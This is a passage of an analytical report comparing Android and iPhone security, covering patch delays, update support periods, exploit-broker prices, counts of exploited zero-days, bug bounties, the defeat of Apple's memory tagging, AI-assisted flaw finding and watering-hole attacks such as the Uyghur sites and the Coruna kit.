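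Project Mainline, Google's name for the system modules it updates through Google Play, covered 25 components when Acar and colleagues wrote. It removes the distributor's delay for those components, which do not include the kernel or the chip drivers.

Phones also stop getting security fixes when their support ends. Google extended security updates for its Pixel phones from five years to seven in 2023, according to *Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (2024). The promise covers only new phones, so most of its benefit will come around 2030. In December 2025, 42.1% of Android devices ran Android 12 or older, for which Google had stopped publishing fixes, according to Kenh14's *Google cảnh báo 1 tỷ người dùng Android đang gặp rủi ro*, a Vietnamese news report.

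Google then ended fixes for Android 13 in March 2026, and its October bulletin covered only Android 14 and newer, according to Arntz. In the December figures, 44% of devices ran those versions. If nobody had upgraded since, 56% of Android devices would now get no new system fixes. The true share must be lower, since people have bought new phones and makers have moved some old ones to newer versions. Several hundred million devices are still likely to be without new fixes, and delivering fixes faster will not help them.

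Since June 2025, European Union ecodesign rules have required makers that provide operating system updates to keep offering them free for at least five years after they stop selling a model. Makers must also deliver security updates within four months after the update's source code becomes public. That is about twice the 63 days that Acar and colleagues found for phones on twice-yearly updates, so the deadline will probably matter only for the slowest models. Samsung's overall average of 140 days is longer, but the patch levels that it assigned years late inflate that figure. The rules apply to makers "if they provide" updates, which may let a maker avoid them by arguing that it never promised any. The five-year period should matter more than the deadline, especially for cheap phones, but it is too soon for data on whether makers comply.

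Google's latest and most contested change is to hold all but urgent fixes for quarterly bulletins in March, June, September and December. Android Authority reports that the July 2025 bulletin was the first of 120 to list no flaws. The January and February 2026 bulletins were also empty, and in March Google fixed 10 critical flaws and 107 rated high, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Android* (2026). April and May brought a single critical fix each. In September Google fixed 180 flaws, 32 of them critical, according to *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新* (2026), from the Japanese site 窓の杜. In October, between quarterly bulletins, it fixed 25, according to Arghire's *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

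Android Authority explains that Google decides whether a fix is urgent by the real-world threat, such as evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, rather than by its severity rating. A critical flaw with no known attacks can therefore wait for the next quarterly bulletin, which would explain why September's listed 32 critical flaws.

The lighter months are supposed to help phone makers ship updates more regularly. Android Enterprise, Google's forum for business customers, says makers may now include a fix in their phones before the public bulletin appears. A diligent maker could in principle deliver fixes faster than under the old system. OSnews objects that makers can now look punctual by shipping a quarterly bulletin's fixes on time, although the flaws have been known for months.

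That objection also applies to the research by Acar and colleagues, who measure delay from the day Google publishes a patch level. If Google holds a fix for ten weeks until the next quarterly bulletin and a phone maker ships it ten days after the bulletin, their method would count a delay of ten days.

By that measure, delays have shrunk. Xiaomi took 163 days to ship the December 2018 patch level, 40 to 45 days for patch levels in 2020 and 2021, and 25 days in 2023. Samsung's updates became much more regular after the June 2018 patch level. Treble and Google's pressure on makers probably both helped, though the records don't show how much each contributed. All of this improvement was in the distributor's delay, and the records don't show how long a fix had existed before Google's bulletin.

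### A fix that took 339 days

SQLite is an open-source database program that Android uses to store data. Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026), a post by a developer who has contributed fixes to GrapheneOS, follows one SQLite flaw from repair to release.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on 27 June 2025 and published a new version the next day. Google requested a public identification number for the flaw on 15 July, so it knew about the flaw by then. On 24 July SQLite's developers added the fix to the older version line that Android 16 uses. At some point after that, Google put the new SQLite into the preview patches it sends privately to phone makers. It gave the flaw a second identification number and kept that number secret, although the fix and the first number were already public.

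On 25 September, 90 days after the repair, GrapheneOS shipped the preview patch to users who had opted into early fixes. On 2 October it decided to give everyone the newer SQLite. Google published its public bulletin on 1 June 2026, and the patch in it only updated Android to the SQLite version from the previous July.

Google's bulletin came 339 days after the original fix. SQLite's developers took the first 27 days to repair the version line that Android uses, and another 312 passed between that release and the bulletin. The usual delay from distributors began only then. Based on the averages from the earlier studies, a phone on quarterly updates would get the fix about 41 days after the bulletin, and its owner would install it about 11 days later, some 13 months after the original fix.

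Google's new rules allowed phone makers to ship the fix much sooner, and GrapheneOS did, but waiting for the public bulletin was not unusual. The post does not report any attack that used the flaw, and Google may have judged that it posed little danger on Android. Divested says such delays are closer to the norm than the exception, but a single case chosen by a critic can't establish that.

### Linux fixes on Google's own phones

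Better evidence comes from the Linux kernel, the largest piece of outside code in Android. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) traced fixes for 17 kernel flaws that they had shown an ordinary Android app could exploit. They recorded when Linux developers published each fix, when it reached the kernel versions that Google maintains for Android, and when it arrived on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10.

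Linux fixes reached Google's kernel versions fairly quickly, after a median of 21.5 days among the versions that received them. The median rises to at least 71 days when it includes versions that never got the fix or had not got it yet. Fixes took much longer to reach Pixel phones. In the eight cases where a fix had reached a phone, the median was 181 days after the Linux fix. In nine other cases the phones were still vulnerable when the researchers stopped counting, after a median of at least 154 days. The median is still about 150 days when measured from the public announcement of each flaw, which usually came some weeks after the fix.

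The sample is only eight cases on two phone models, and the researchers picked flaws that turned out to be exploitable, which may not be typical. The cause they found for the delays is more general. Google regularly adds Linux fixes to its main kernel versions, but each phone runs a dated copy of one of these, and only selected fixes go into the copy. A copy that fixed one of the flaws was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 stayed on an older copy until at least 15 September. It went through three firmware releases in that time, two of which updated the kernel without fixing the flaw. Four of the eight fixes arrived only because Google moved the phone to a different copy.

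Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in an Android Security Bulletin by the autumn of 2026. The researchers suggest that without a bulletin entry nobody treats a fix as urgent, so it waits for the next general kernel update. Publicity seems to speed up delivery. Fixes for widely publicized flaws took a median of 96 days to reach the phones once a suitable kernel was ready, compared with 161 days for the others. This evidence is weak because one group had only three flaws and the other five.

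Acar and colleagues, who treat Google as the standard for other makers, found that Pixel phones got every monthly patch level without delay. Both findings can be correct, because Pixels get everything in the bulletin promptly but most of these kernel fixes were never in a bulletin.

The problem already existed in 2015, when Thomas and colleagues calculated how old outside software was when a new version of Android first included it. Linux versions were 137 days old on average, OpenSSL versions 120 days and those of another cryptography library 239. They measured whole versions rather than individual security fixes, so 137 and 181 days are not directly comparable. But a decade of work on Treble, Mainline and bulletins has produced no visible improvement in how quickly Android takes in outside software.

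### iPhones, current and old

Apple's fixes reach all the phones they are meant for on the same day because no other company has to approve or adapt them. The only remaining delay is the time users take to install them, and iPhone owners move to new versions quickly. In June 2025, nine months after releasing iOS 18, Apple reported that 82% of the iPhones using its App Store were running it. By contrast, Kenh14 reports that 7.5% of Android devices had Android 16 in December 2025, six months after its release.

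The difference in versions between Android phones and iPhones exaggerates the difference in security. An Android phone that stays on Android 15 can still receive fixes from Google's bulletins, whereas Apple normally stops updating an old version of iOS on iPhones that can run the new one. An iPhone 14 owner who kept iOS 18 because they disliked iOS 26 was therefore in much the same position as the owner of an Android phone that no longer gets updates, except that a free update would solve the problem.

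Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* describes an update released on 24 March 2026, at first only for older devices. On 1 April Apple made an exception and opened it to newer iPhones still on iOS 18, up to the iPhone 16, because attackers were using the DarkSword exploit kit against unpatched phones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Expands iOS 18 Security Updates Amid DarkSword Threat* reports that the fixes dated from 2025, so people who had stayed on iOS 18 had gone months without fixes that Apple had already written. Apple also began sending notices to the lock screens of phones with outdated software.

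Apple supports old phones for a long time. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Apple released fixes for iOS 15 and iOS 16 in March, and iDrop News' *Holding Out on iOS 26?* reports that the spring patches covered iPhones going back to 2015. Samsung phones in Acar and colleagues' data received updates for about two years on average. Even if Samsung's newest phones do much better, few Android phones from 2015 can have received a security fix in 2026.

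But older iPhones get fixes later. The iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, released in 2018, cannot run iOS 26, so they depend on Apple's updates to iOS 18. Three flaws from 2026 show the delay.

| What the flaw allowed | Fixed for iPhone 11 and later | Fixed for iPhone XS, XS Max and XR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious audio file could corrupt memory | 27 July | 17 August | 21 days |
| An app could obtain sensitive data through the audio system | 17 August | 26 October | 70 days |
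| A malicious file could run an attacker's code | 28 September | 26 October | 28 days |

Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* and *About the security content of iOS 18.7.10 and iPadOS 18.7.10* both list the first flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches iOS and macOS* counted 108 fixes across Apple's systems on 17 August. Of these, 87 were for iOS 18 alone, presumably in large part because newer phones had received their fixes in July. None of the flaws was known to be under attack.

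The second flaw has a longer history than the table shows. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6.1 and iPadOS 26.6.1* (2026), the fixes in that release first appeared in test versions of iOS 27, so people testing the new system had them before most customers. Soha's *Apple có tin vui cho tất cả người dùng 3 mẫu iPhone* lists the same flaw among the October fixes for iOS 18.

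The third flaw was in Core Graphics, the part of the system that draws images and PDF files. Apple said that someone may have already exploited it in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on particular people, according to Help Net Security's *Apple squashes zero-day bug exploited in "extremely sophisticated" attack (CVE-2026-86950)* (2026). iOS 27 appeared not to be affected. *Apple Patches CoreGraphics Zero Day Exploited in Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) dates Apple's announcement to 28 September, and Gulf News' *Still using an older iPhone?* dates the fix for the three old models to 26 October.

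During those four weeks, anyone could compare the old and new versions of iOS 26 to locate the flaw, while iPhone XR owners had no fix to install. The danger to most owners was small, because the known attack was aimed at a few people, and there is no public evidence that anyone attacked an old iPhone during the gap. For a journalist or activist with an iPhone XR, the danger was serious. Apple may have needed the time to adapt the fix to iOS 18 and test it, but no other company was involved.

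9to5Mac reported in August that Apple plans to release security updates more often because of the growing risk of hacking with AI.

Outsiders mostly cannot see how long Apple takes to write a fix. Shehada and Qian could date every step of a Linux fix because Linux and Google publish the history of their kernel code. Apple publishes when a fix ships, but seldom says when it learned of the flaw. Outsiders can therefore measure more of Google's delay than of Apple's, so comparing only the measurable delays will favour Apple.

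### Which delays openness causes

The distributor's delay exists because Android is open. Phone makers can alter the system, so they must adapt each fix to their own version. Google's own phones skip this step and get bulletin fixes at once. But openness does not determine how long the step takes. Xiaomi cut its delay from 163 days to 25 while Android stayed just as open, and the same company can keep one version of a phone up to date while neglecting another. Those differences come from money and effort, as Farhang and colleagues' model of phone makers' incentives would predict.

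Openness also adds indirectly to the software maker's delay. Google holds back fixes so that dozens of companies can prepare, and it moved to quarterly bulletins to make their work easier. If Google supplied every Android phone itself, it would have no reason to do either. These practices probably account for part of the 312 days that the SQLite fix spent waiting. But Google both maintains the kernel versions and ships the Pixel, so the six months that the Linux fixes took to reach a Pixel resulted from how Google organises its own updates, not from openness. Apple's four-week delay in the autumn of 2026 likewise resulted from its choice of which phones to update first.

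On both systems, how soon users install an update depends on whether it installs automatically, how much it changes and whether they trust it, and has little to do with openness. Apple's practice of tying security fixes to a new version of iOS discourages people who dislike that version from updating, and Apple could change that practice without making iOS more open.

How long a phone gets updates is also a business decision, since Google can promise seven years of them on an open system. But anyone may build an Android phone, so some brands promise no updates, and many of their phones are among the cheapest on sale. This doesn't happen with iPhones, because Apple decides how long each one gets updates.

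A month of delay is somewhat more dangerous when the fix is public source code. When Linux or SQLite publishes a fix, an attacker can read the repaired code and see what was wrong. On a closed system, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs from before and after the fix, which takes more skill and time but is routine for specialists. Android's longest waits are for fixes that are already public as source code. Apple faces the same problem where iOS uses open-source components, but it can put a fix on nearly every current iPhone as soon as the fix is ready.

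## What exploit buyers pay for Android and iPhone attacks

Since at least 2015, companies that buy secret attacks on phones have advertised the prices they will pay. If they pay more for an attack on an iPhone than for an equivalent attack on Android, the iPhone may be harder to break into. Unlike infection counts, these prices do not depend on anyone finding the victims.

### How brokers work and why price might measure security

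Exploit brokers buy exploits from the researchers who write them and sell them to governments, or to companies that supply governments with spyware. They do not tell Apple or Google about the flaws the exploits use, because a fix would destroy most of an exploit's value. Brokers also sell to each other. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) reports that, according to people in the trade, each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15% to the price.

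Researchers use brokers because government buyers are hard to find without personal contacts. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) interviewed about thirty people from the industry and government for *Crash (exploit) and burn* and found that an exploit may pass through several middlemen. The buyer often doesn't know who found the flaw, and the researcher doesn't know how many governments now have it.

Exploit prices may indicate how secure a phone is, because exploits should sell for more if the phone takes longer to attack. According to DeSombre Bernsen, an exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work. After finding a flaw, the researcher has to establish that it is useful and that the attack works reliably without alerting the victim, and find out which versions of the software it works on. Apple or Google may fix the flaw in the meantime.

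The lowest price that covers the work is roughly

w × m / s

where w is the monthly cost of a researcher, m the number of months an exploit takes, and s the share of projects that end in a sale. Suppose that a researcher costs $30,000 a month. One exploit then costs between $180,000 and $540,000, and a chain of three costs between $540,000 and $1.62 million. If half of all projects fail, the range for the chain doubles to between $1.08 million and $3.24 million.

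### The published offers

In September 2015, the exploit broker Zerodium offered a prize for remote control of the newest iPhones, which Fortune (2015) called the largest on record for this kind of exploit. A year later, Zerodium raised its regular iPhone price from $500,000 to $1.5 million, as Reisinger (2016) reported in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*. Its September 2019 price list put Android exploits above iOS exploits for the first time, according to *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions.

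Zerodium's rivals have mostly offered the same for both systems, or slightly more for iPhones. Security Affairs reports that Crowdfense, which sells to governments, had a single price for both in 2019. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reports that the Russian broker Operation Zero also offered the same for both in 2023. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* reports that Crowdfense offered more for iPhones in 2024. In August 2025 Advanced Security Solutions, a start-up in the United Arab Emirates, offered one price for exploits that let a buyer take over a phone with a text message, whatever the type of phone (Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025)). The latest company to advertise large sums is IRIS C2, an American start-up that Krebs on Security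 (2026) investigated in July.

| Date | Buyer | Top offer for iPhone | Top offer for Android | iPhone offer divided by Android offer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million | No matching contest | – | Fortune |
| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | $200,000 | 7.5 | Reisinger |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | 0.8 | CERT-EU |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | 1 | Security Affairs |
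| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million | 1 | SecurityWeek |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million | Up to $5 million | Up to 1.4 | SC Media |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million | $20 million | 1 | Red Hot Cyber |
| 2026 | IRIS C2 | "Million-dollar" payouts for popular software in general | Same | – | Krebs on Security |

Zerodium's 2016 price was for full access to the user's data and device, while its 2019 prices were for zero-click attacks that survive a restart. The ratio of iPhone to Android prices within one list is therefore better evidence than the rise in prices from one list to the next. That ratio fell from 7.5 in 2016 to about 1 from 2019 onwards.

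Bekrar said in 2016 that sophisticated attacks on iOS 10 were about 7.5 times harder than attacks on Android. His $1.5 million price for iOS attacks was exactly 7.5 times his $200,000 price for Android attacks, so he may have been restating his prices. His estimate is therefore poor evidence that the prices reflected how hard the attacks were.

### Offers and confirmed sales

An advertised price is a maximum, and the buyer decides whether to pay it. Zerodium's 2015 contest let the company turn down any exploit for any reason, and Fortune could not say whether the contest was a publicity stunt. CPO Magazine suggests that the simplest explanation for Operation Zero's $20 million offer is that the company did not intend to pay anywhere near that much. IRIS C2's prices are an even weaker guide to the market, because Krebs on Security found that two convicted felons ran it and that their earlier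 ventures included fake intelligence companies. Crowdfense's 2024 programme had a total budget of $30 million, enough for only four iPhone chains at its top price.

Known payments are much smaller than the advertised prices. Reisinger mentions reports that the FBI paid $1 million in 2016 to get into the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI already had the phone, so it did not need a remote attack like those brokers advertise for. *Рынок 0-day уязвимостей*, on the Russian-language site miner-world.ru, reports that Operation Zero's supplier sold eight exploits stolen from an American contractor for $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. These exploits were stolen and may not all have been for phones, but their average price is less than a hundredth of Operation Zero's advertised maximum.

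The best-documented recent payments for phone exploits come from Pwn2Own, a contest whose organisers report the flaws to manufacturers. Contestants in Ireland earned $560,000 in October 2026 for several exploits against Google's Pixel 10 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). They also gained publicity and avoided the legal risks of selling to spies, so they may have accepted less than a broker would pay.

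A researcher can receive far less than the final customer pays. A former White House cybersecurity official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market may sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the customer may end up paying $750,000 to $1 million. With markups of 15%, the price would take about fourteen resales to rise from $100,000 to $750,000, so ordinary markups explain little of the gap unless the chain is extremely long. The rest presumably comes from the researcher's ignorance, larger markups than people admit to, and work that others do on the exploit.

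Some customers do not buy single exploits. They may pay a flat fee for a year's access to everything a company finds, or rent an exploit, as in the iPhone case that Antipov (2026) describes in *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть*. A broker selling the same exploit to several customers can also afford to pay the researcher more than any one customer would. Published offers therefore give a rough idea of what brokers want, but they are unreliable evidence of what anyone pays. The largest sales may be secret, so the small payments on record don't prove that nobody has paid the advertised maximum.

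### The 2019 reversal

Bekrar gave Vice two reasons why Zerodium had priced Android attacks above iOS ones. He said that researchers had moved into iPhone hacking full time and flooded the market, mostly with attacks through Safari and iMessage, and that Zerodium had begun to refuse some of them. He also said that Android security was improving with every release and that full chains for Android, especially zero-click ones, took a lot of time to develop (Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*).

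Crowdfense's director, Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, agreed that there were more iPhone chains for sale but said many were not good enough for intelligence agencies. He gave a different reason for Android's higher price. An attack on one version of iOS will most likely work on every iPhone that runs it, but Android varies so much between phones that a single attack on all of them is "almost impossible to find". He added that some important people were switching to Android, which made a good Android chain more valuable.

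Bekrar gave security reasons, though he had a commercial interest in doing so. Telling researchers that iPhone exploits are plentiful helps a broker buy them cheaply, and offering a record price attracts researchers to the Android exploits the broker lacks. Zapparoli Manzoni cited both security and demand.

The price changes were also less dramatic than the headlines suggested. CERT-EU wrote that the price of a zero-click iPhone attack had dropped by $500,000 to $2 million, but Vice reported that it had stayed at $2 million. The $500,000 drop was in the price of one-click attacks, in which the victim has to open a link. That price fell from $1.5 million to $1 million, and the $2.5 million for Android was a new entry on the list, according to The Daily Swig's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts*. Zerodium also raised its price for zero-click attacks on WhatsApp. There was no sign that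 the most powerful iPhone attacks had become cheaper.

A few days earlier, Google had exposed a group that had been attacking iPhones through websites for years. The security researcher Dean Pierce told The Daily Swig that losing so many iPhone exploits at once should have raised the price. He wondered whether demand had fallen because the spyware company NSO Group could no longer sell to Saudi Arabia, but doubted that one customer could move prices so much. If Bekrar was right that the market was flooded, plenty of other exploits could replace the ones Google had exposed.

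### Demand, coverage and lifespan

The cost of the work sets the lowest price a seller will accept. The most a buyer will pay depends on how useful the exploit is, roughly

v × n × t

where v is what a month's access to one person's phone is worth to the buyer, n the number of targets whose phones the exploit works on, and t the number of months before someone fixes the flaw. None of these is a measure of how hard the exploit was to write.

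Suppose an agency wants to watch 20 people and values access to each at $20,000 a month. Fourteen of them have iPhones, and one iPhone exploit works on all fourteen. The other six have various Android phones, and one Android exploit works on three of them. If both exploits last six months, the iPhone exploit is worth 14 × 6 × $20,000 = $1.68 million and the Android exploit is worth 3 × 6 × $20,000 = $360,000, a difference of almost five times even if both took the same work to develop.

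Now suppose some of the targets switch, so that 12 have Android phones and 8 have iPhones, and a researcher finds an exploit that works on all 12 Android phones. The Android exploit is now worth $1.44 million and the iPhone exploit $960,000, so the ranking has reversed even though neither phone's security has changed.

Android's variety lowers the value of an exploit that works on only a few models and raises the cost of developing one that works on many. A high price for a chain that covers all of Android may therefore reflect the labour of making it work on phones from dozens of manufacturers, even if each phone is no harder to attack than an iPhone.

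The price of an exploit depends on how many people are selling. If many researchers have iPhone exploits to sell, as Bekrar claimed in 2019, they compete, and the price falls towards the cost of the work. If only one has a working exploit, the price can rise towards the most that a buyer will pay. Operation Zero raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million in a single step, and attacking phones cannot have become a hundred times harder at once. The company cited high demand. Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that the prices might be temporary and depended heavily on what was available on the market, Cyber Security News reported. He also claimed that Zerodium and Crowdfense probably paid more than their public lists showed. Part of the price may compensate sellers for risk, since the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, according to miner-world.ru.

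A price of $20 million is about six times the upper end of the estimated labour cost of a chain, so labour can't explain it unless researchers cost far more than $30,000 a month or most projects fail. The 2019 offers of $2 million and $2.5 million are within the estimated range, so they more plausibly reflect difficulty, though demand could also have produced them.

The prices are some evidence against a large difference in security between current iPhones and the best current Android phones. If a broker offered the same price for both when one was much easier to attack, it would receive mostly exploits for the easier one and overpay for them. Equal offers therefore suggest that the broker expects similar difficulty, or that it doesn't expect to pay. Crowdfense's higher iPhone price in 2024 is modest evidence in Apple's favour, though the ranges meet at $5 million. Google's defenders would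 expect roughly this near-equality, which is also consistent with the update researchers' view that the cost of an attack follows the value of the targets.

The offers are for attacks on phones with current software, so a $5 million price for an attack on the newest version of Android does almost nothing to protect an owner whose phone stopped receiving updates in 2022. The NoVoice malware used Android flaws that had been public for years, and criminals could obtain working attacks on them without paying a broker.

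### Zero-days that attackers have used

Another way to compare platforms is to count the zero-days that attackers have used. Google's threat researchers do this every year for all kinds of software. Of the 100 they counted in 2023, 17 affected phone operating systems, compared with 9 of 78 in 2024 and 15 of 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*). These phone totals combine Android and iOS.

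Totals by manufacturer come closer to a comparison. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, 11 of the 90 zero-days in 2025 were in Google's products and 8 were in Apple's. But Google's total includes flaws in Chrome on ordinary computers, and Apple's includes flaws in Macs. Google's total could also leave out some attacks on Android phones. Charrier and colleagues describe attackers using flaws in Qualcomm's graphics software to break out of Chrome's sandbox on Android, and a count by manufacturer would normally assign those flaws to Qualcomm. The difference between 11 and 8 is too small and too uncertain to rank the two phone systems.

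The rise from 9 phone zero-days to 15 doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. Several chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws, and if every chain had used three, 15 zero-days would make up only five chains. Researchers also recovered complete chains more often in 2025 than before, when they had sometimes found only one of several flaws. Google's team thinks phones' stronger defences explain part of the rise, because attackers need more flaws to achieve the same result.

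Counts also leave out a flaw until an investigator finds an attack that used it, so Bill Marczak's complaint about iPhones applies here too. Charrier and colleagues say that attackers have become better at hiding. Google is also counting flaws in both its own products and a competitor's, although it attributed more of them to its own.

In the 2025 count, more zero-days were attributed to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups for the first time. This is good evidence that the exploit market supplies real attacks, even if the advertised prices are unreliable.

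### What Apple and Google pay

Apple and Google also buy information about flaws through bug bounty programmes and, unlike brokers, fix the flaws. In 2016 Apple announced rewards of up to $200,000, when Zerodium was offering $1.5 million. Google's top reward was also $200,000 in 2019, when Zerodium was offering $2.5 million for an Android exploit, more than twelve times as much.

In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million for exploit chains that can do what mercenary spyware does. Apple said bonuses could more than double that amount, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*. The bonuses cover flaws in test versions of its software and ways around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features attackers often use. Apple's top reward has risen tenfold since 2016, while the top published broker offers for iPhones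 rose from $1.5 million to $20 million.

Bounties have some of the same defects as broker prices. They are maximums, and the company decides how serious each flaw is. A researcher may accept less from Apple than from a broker because the sale is legal, the payment is more certain, and nobody will use the flaw to spy on a journalist. The company also has a reputation to protect, and Apple advertised its reward as the highest in the industry. The increase shows that Apple thinks it needs to pay millions to compete for the best iPhone attacks. It is much weaker evidence of how hard those attacks are compared with attacks on Android.

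### Memory Integrity Enforcement and its defeat

Apple's most ambitious recent attempt to make iPhones harder to attack is Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), its own form of memory tagging, introduced with the A19 chip in 2025. Tagging is meant to catch memory errors, which were behind roughly 35% of the zero-days that Google counted that year. A defence that blocked most of these errors would force attackers to find rarer flaws or combine more of them, so an exploit chain should take more months to build.

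In October 2026 the security firm Calif showed that a skilled team could still break into an iPhone. At the Hexacon conference in Paris on 16 October, it demonstrated an attack that gave it full administrative control of an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, even after a restart. A week later Calif did the same to Apple's new iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale. Apple released iOS 27.2 on 26 October, and according to iTnews, Calif's researcher Stefan Esser said it fixed most of the flaws involved.

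On 3 November Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro under its control with Lockdown Mode switched on. The owner first had to accept a file from the attacker, which Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026) calls a real limit. Calif kept control after the phone updated to iOS 27.2, but it is unclear whether the attack would work on a phone already running that version. Apple had earlier said it knew of no successful spyware attack on an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. Five days after the video, Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026).

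These demonstrations do not show that any stranger can take over any iPhone. Menow's *Un iPhone 18 Pro sous iOS 27.0.1 conserve son jailbreak après redémarrage* points out that the first one covered one model and one version of iOS, and that Calif had not disclosed what an attacker would need beforehand. Calif has not linked its work to any spyware company. It also has not said how long the iPhone attack took, which would show how much harder MIE made it. A team willing to do the work could have succeeded even if MIE had doubled it.

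The Pixel 10 was hacked at Pwn2Own in the same month, so neither Apple's control over its hardware and software nor Google's control over its own phones kept out expert teams. Within ten days of the first demonstration, Apple could fix most of the flaws that Calif used.

### AI systems and the cost of finding flaws

AI systems have started to reduce the work of finding flaws, which could change what prices measure. Apple credited Anthropic's researchers with three of the 163 fixes in iOS 27.2 and OpenAI's with four. AI's contribution is probably larger, because other researchers use the same models and receive credit under their own names. Calif said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had helped it write a Mac kernel exploit in under a week, despite MIE in the M5 chip. That exploit was only one part of an attack, and it targeted a computer rather than a phone, but kernel exploits are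 usually among the hardest parts.

Researchers working with AI found flaws in iOS even though Apple keeps most of its source code closed. Some of those flaws may have been in WebKit or other components whose source code Apple publishes, so the credits for finding them don't show how much closed code slows AI down.

The clearest example on Google's side is in Chrome, the standard browser on most Android phones. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that XBOW, a security company, used a public OpenAI model to build a chain of three Chrome flaws in six days, and values the chain at $250,000. The chain ran on Windows. An attack on Android would need other flaws to take over the phone, but a browser flaw is often the first step. Google has fixed all three flaws.

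Attackers can use AI as well. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor login and did not involve a phone flaw, and Google may have stopped it before the attacker could use it widely. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that Google's researchers later counted an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025, with 22 in August. Those figures cover all software, and AI may be only one reason for the rise.

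Buyers pay for an exploit partly because they believe nobody else knows about the flaw. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026) of the security firm Margin Research uses the term "half-day" for an unknown flaw in software that AI systems are examining so closely that someone else will probably find it soon. An exploit for such a flaw still works, but the buyer has to assume it will work for less time. She expects the market to swing between too many of these exploits and too few, and expects some buyers to think they can make their own.

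Exploits may not become cheaper even if AI makes flaws cheaper to find. Suppose AI cuts the time to develop an exploit from twelve months to three, but manufacturers use the same tools to fix so many flaws that only one project in eight ends in a sale, instead of one in two. If development costs $30,000 a month, the seller has to charge at least $720,000 per exploit to break even in both cases. Exploits will become cheaper if manufacturers are slower than attackers to use AI, but if manufacturers are faster, the few exploits that still work may become more expensive.

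AI systems that help to find flaws may also affect the two phone systems differently. Once a flaw is found, Apple's faster updates shorten the life of an exploit and lower its value, whereas an Android exploit could remain useful for months. That longer life would make Android exploits more valuable to buyers while leaving Android users less safe, so a rising Android price would not necessarily be good news for users. The last offer in the table specifically for phones dates from August 2025, too early to show any of these effects.

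## Leaked exploit tools and mass attacks through websites

Several attacks through websites since 2019 do not fit the belief that iPhone exploits are used only on a few carefully chosen people. High exploit prices encourage this belief, because it seems that only governments could afford an attack that costs millions of dollars, and that they would use it sparingly since every use risks exposing the flaws to Apple.

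### The website attacks on Uyghurs

In early 2019 Google researchers found a small collection of hacked websites that attacked any iPhone whose owner visited them. This is called a watering hole attack, because the attacker waits at a site that the intended victims already use. A successful attack put a monitoring program on the phone without the visitor having to install anything. Google recovered five complete exploit chains, which covered almost every version of iOS from iOS 10 to the then-newest release of iOS 12. Google concluded that a group had spent at least two years attacking iPhone users in certain communities. Apple fixed the flaws on 7 February 2019.

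Journalists later reported that the attackers were targeting Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and that the sites also delivered malware for Android phones and Windows computers. Google had not named a culprit, but most commentators blamed the Chinese government. Schneier on Security's *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs* explains why the discovery surprised specialists. Bruce Schneier had believed that governments used such expensive exploits sparingly, because an exploit used too often would soon be discovered and patched. By his count, this group had used fourteen zero-days against anyone who visited the sites, for two years without being noticed.

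Google estimated that the sites received thousands of visitors a week. At 2,000 a week, that would be about 200,000 visits in two years, but regular readers came back and some visitors didn't use iPhones, so the number of infected iPhones must have been much lower. Apple disputed Google's account of the attack's scale. Even on Google's account, the attackers chose which community's websites to hack, though they did not choose individual targets.

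### How Coruna spread

The next large case involved an exploit kit, attack software that picks the right exploit chain for each visiting device. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits in five chains. Together, the chains could take over iPhones running any version from iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). The kit stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode or the visitor was browsing privately.

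Google saw three groups use Coruna in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against carefully selected targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including online shops and local services, and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on a large set of fake finance websites. They attacked vulnerable iPhones in any country, and a pop-up on at least one site urged visitors to come back on an iPhone.

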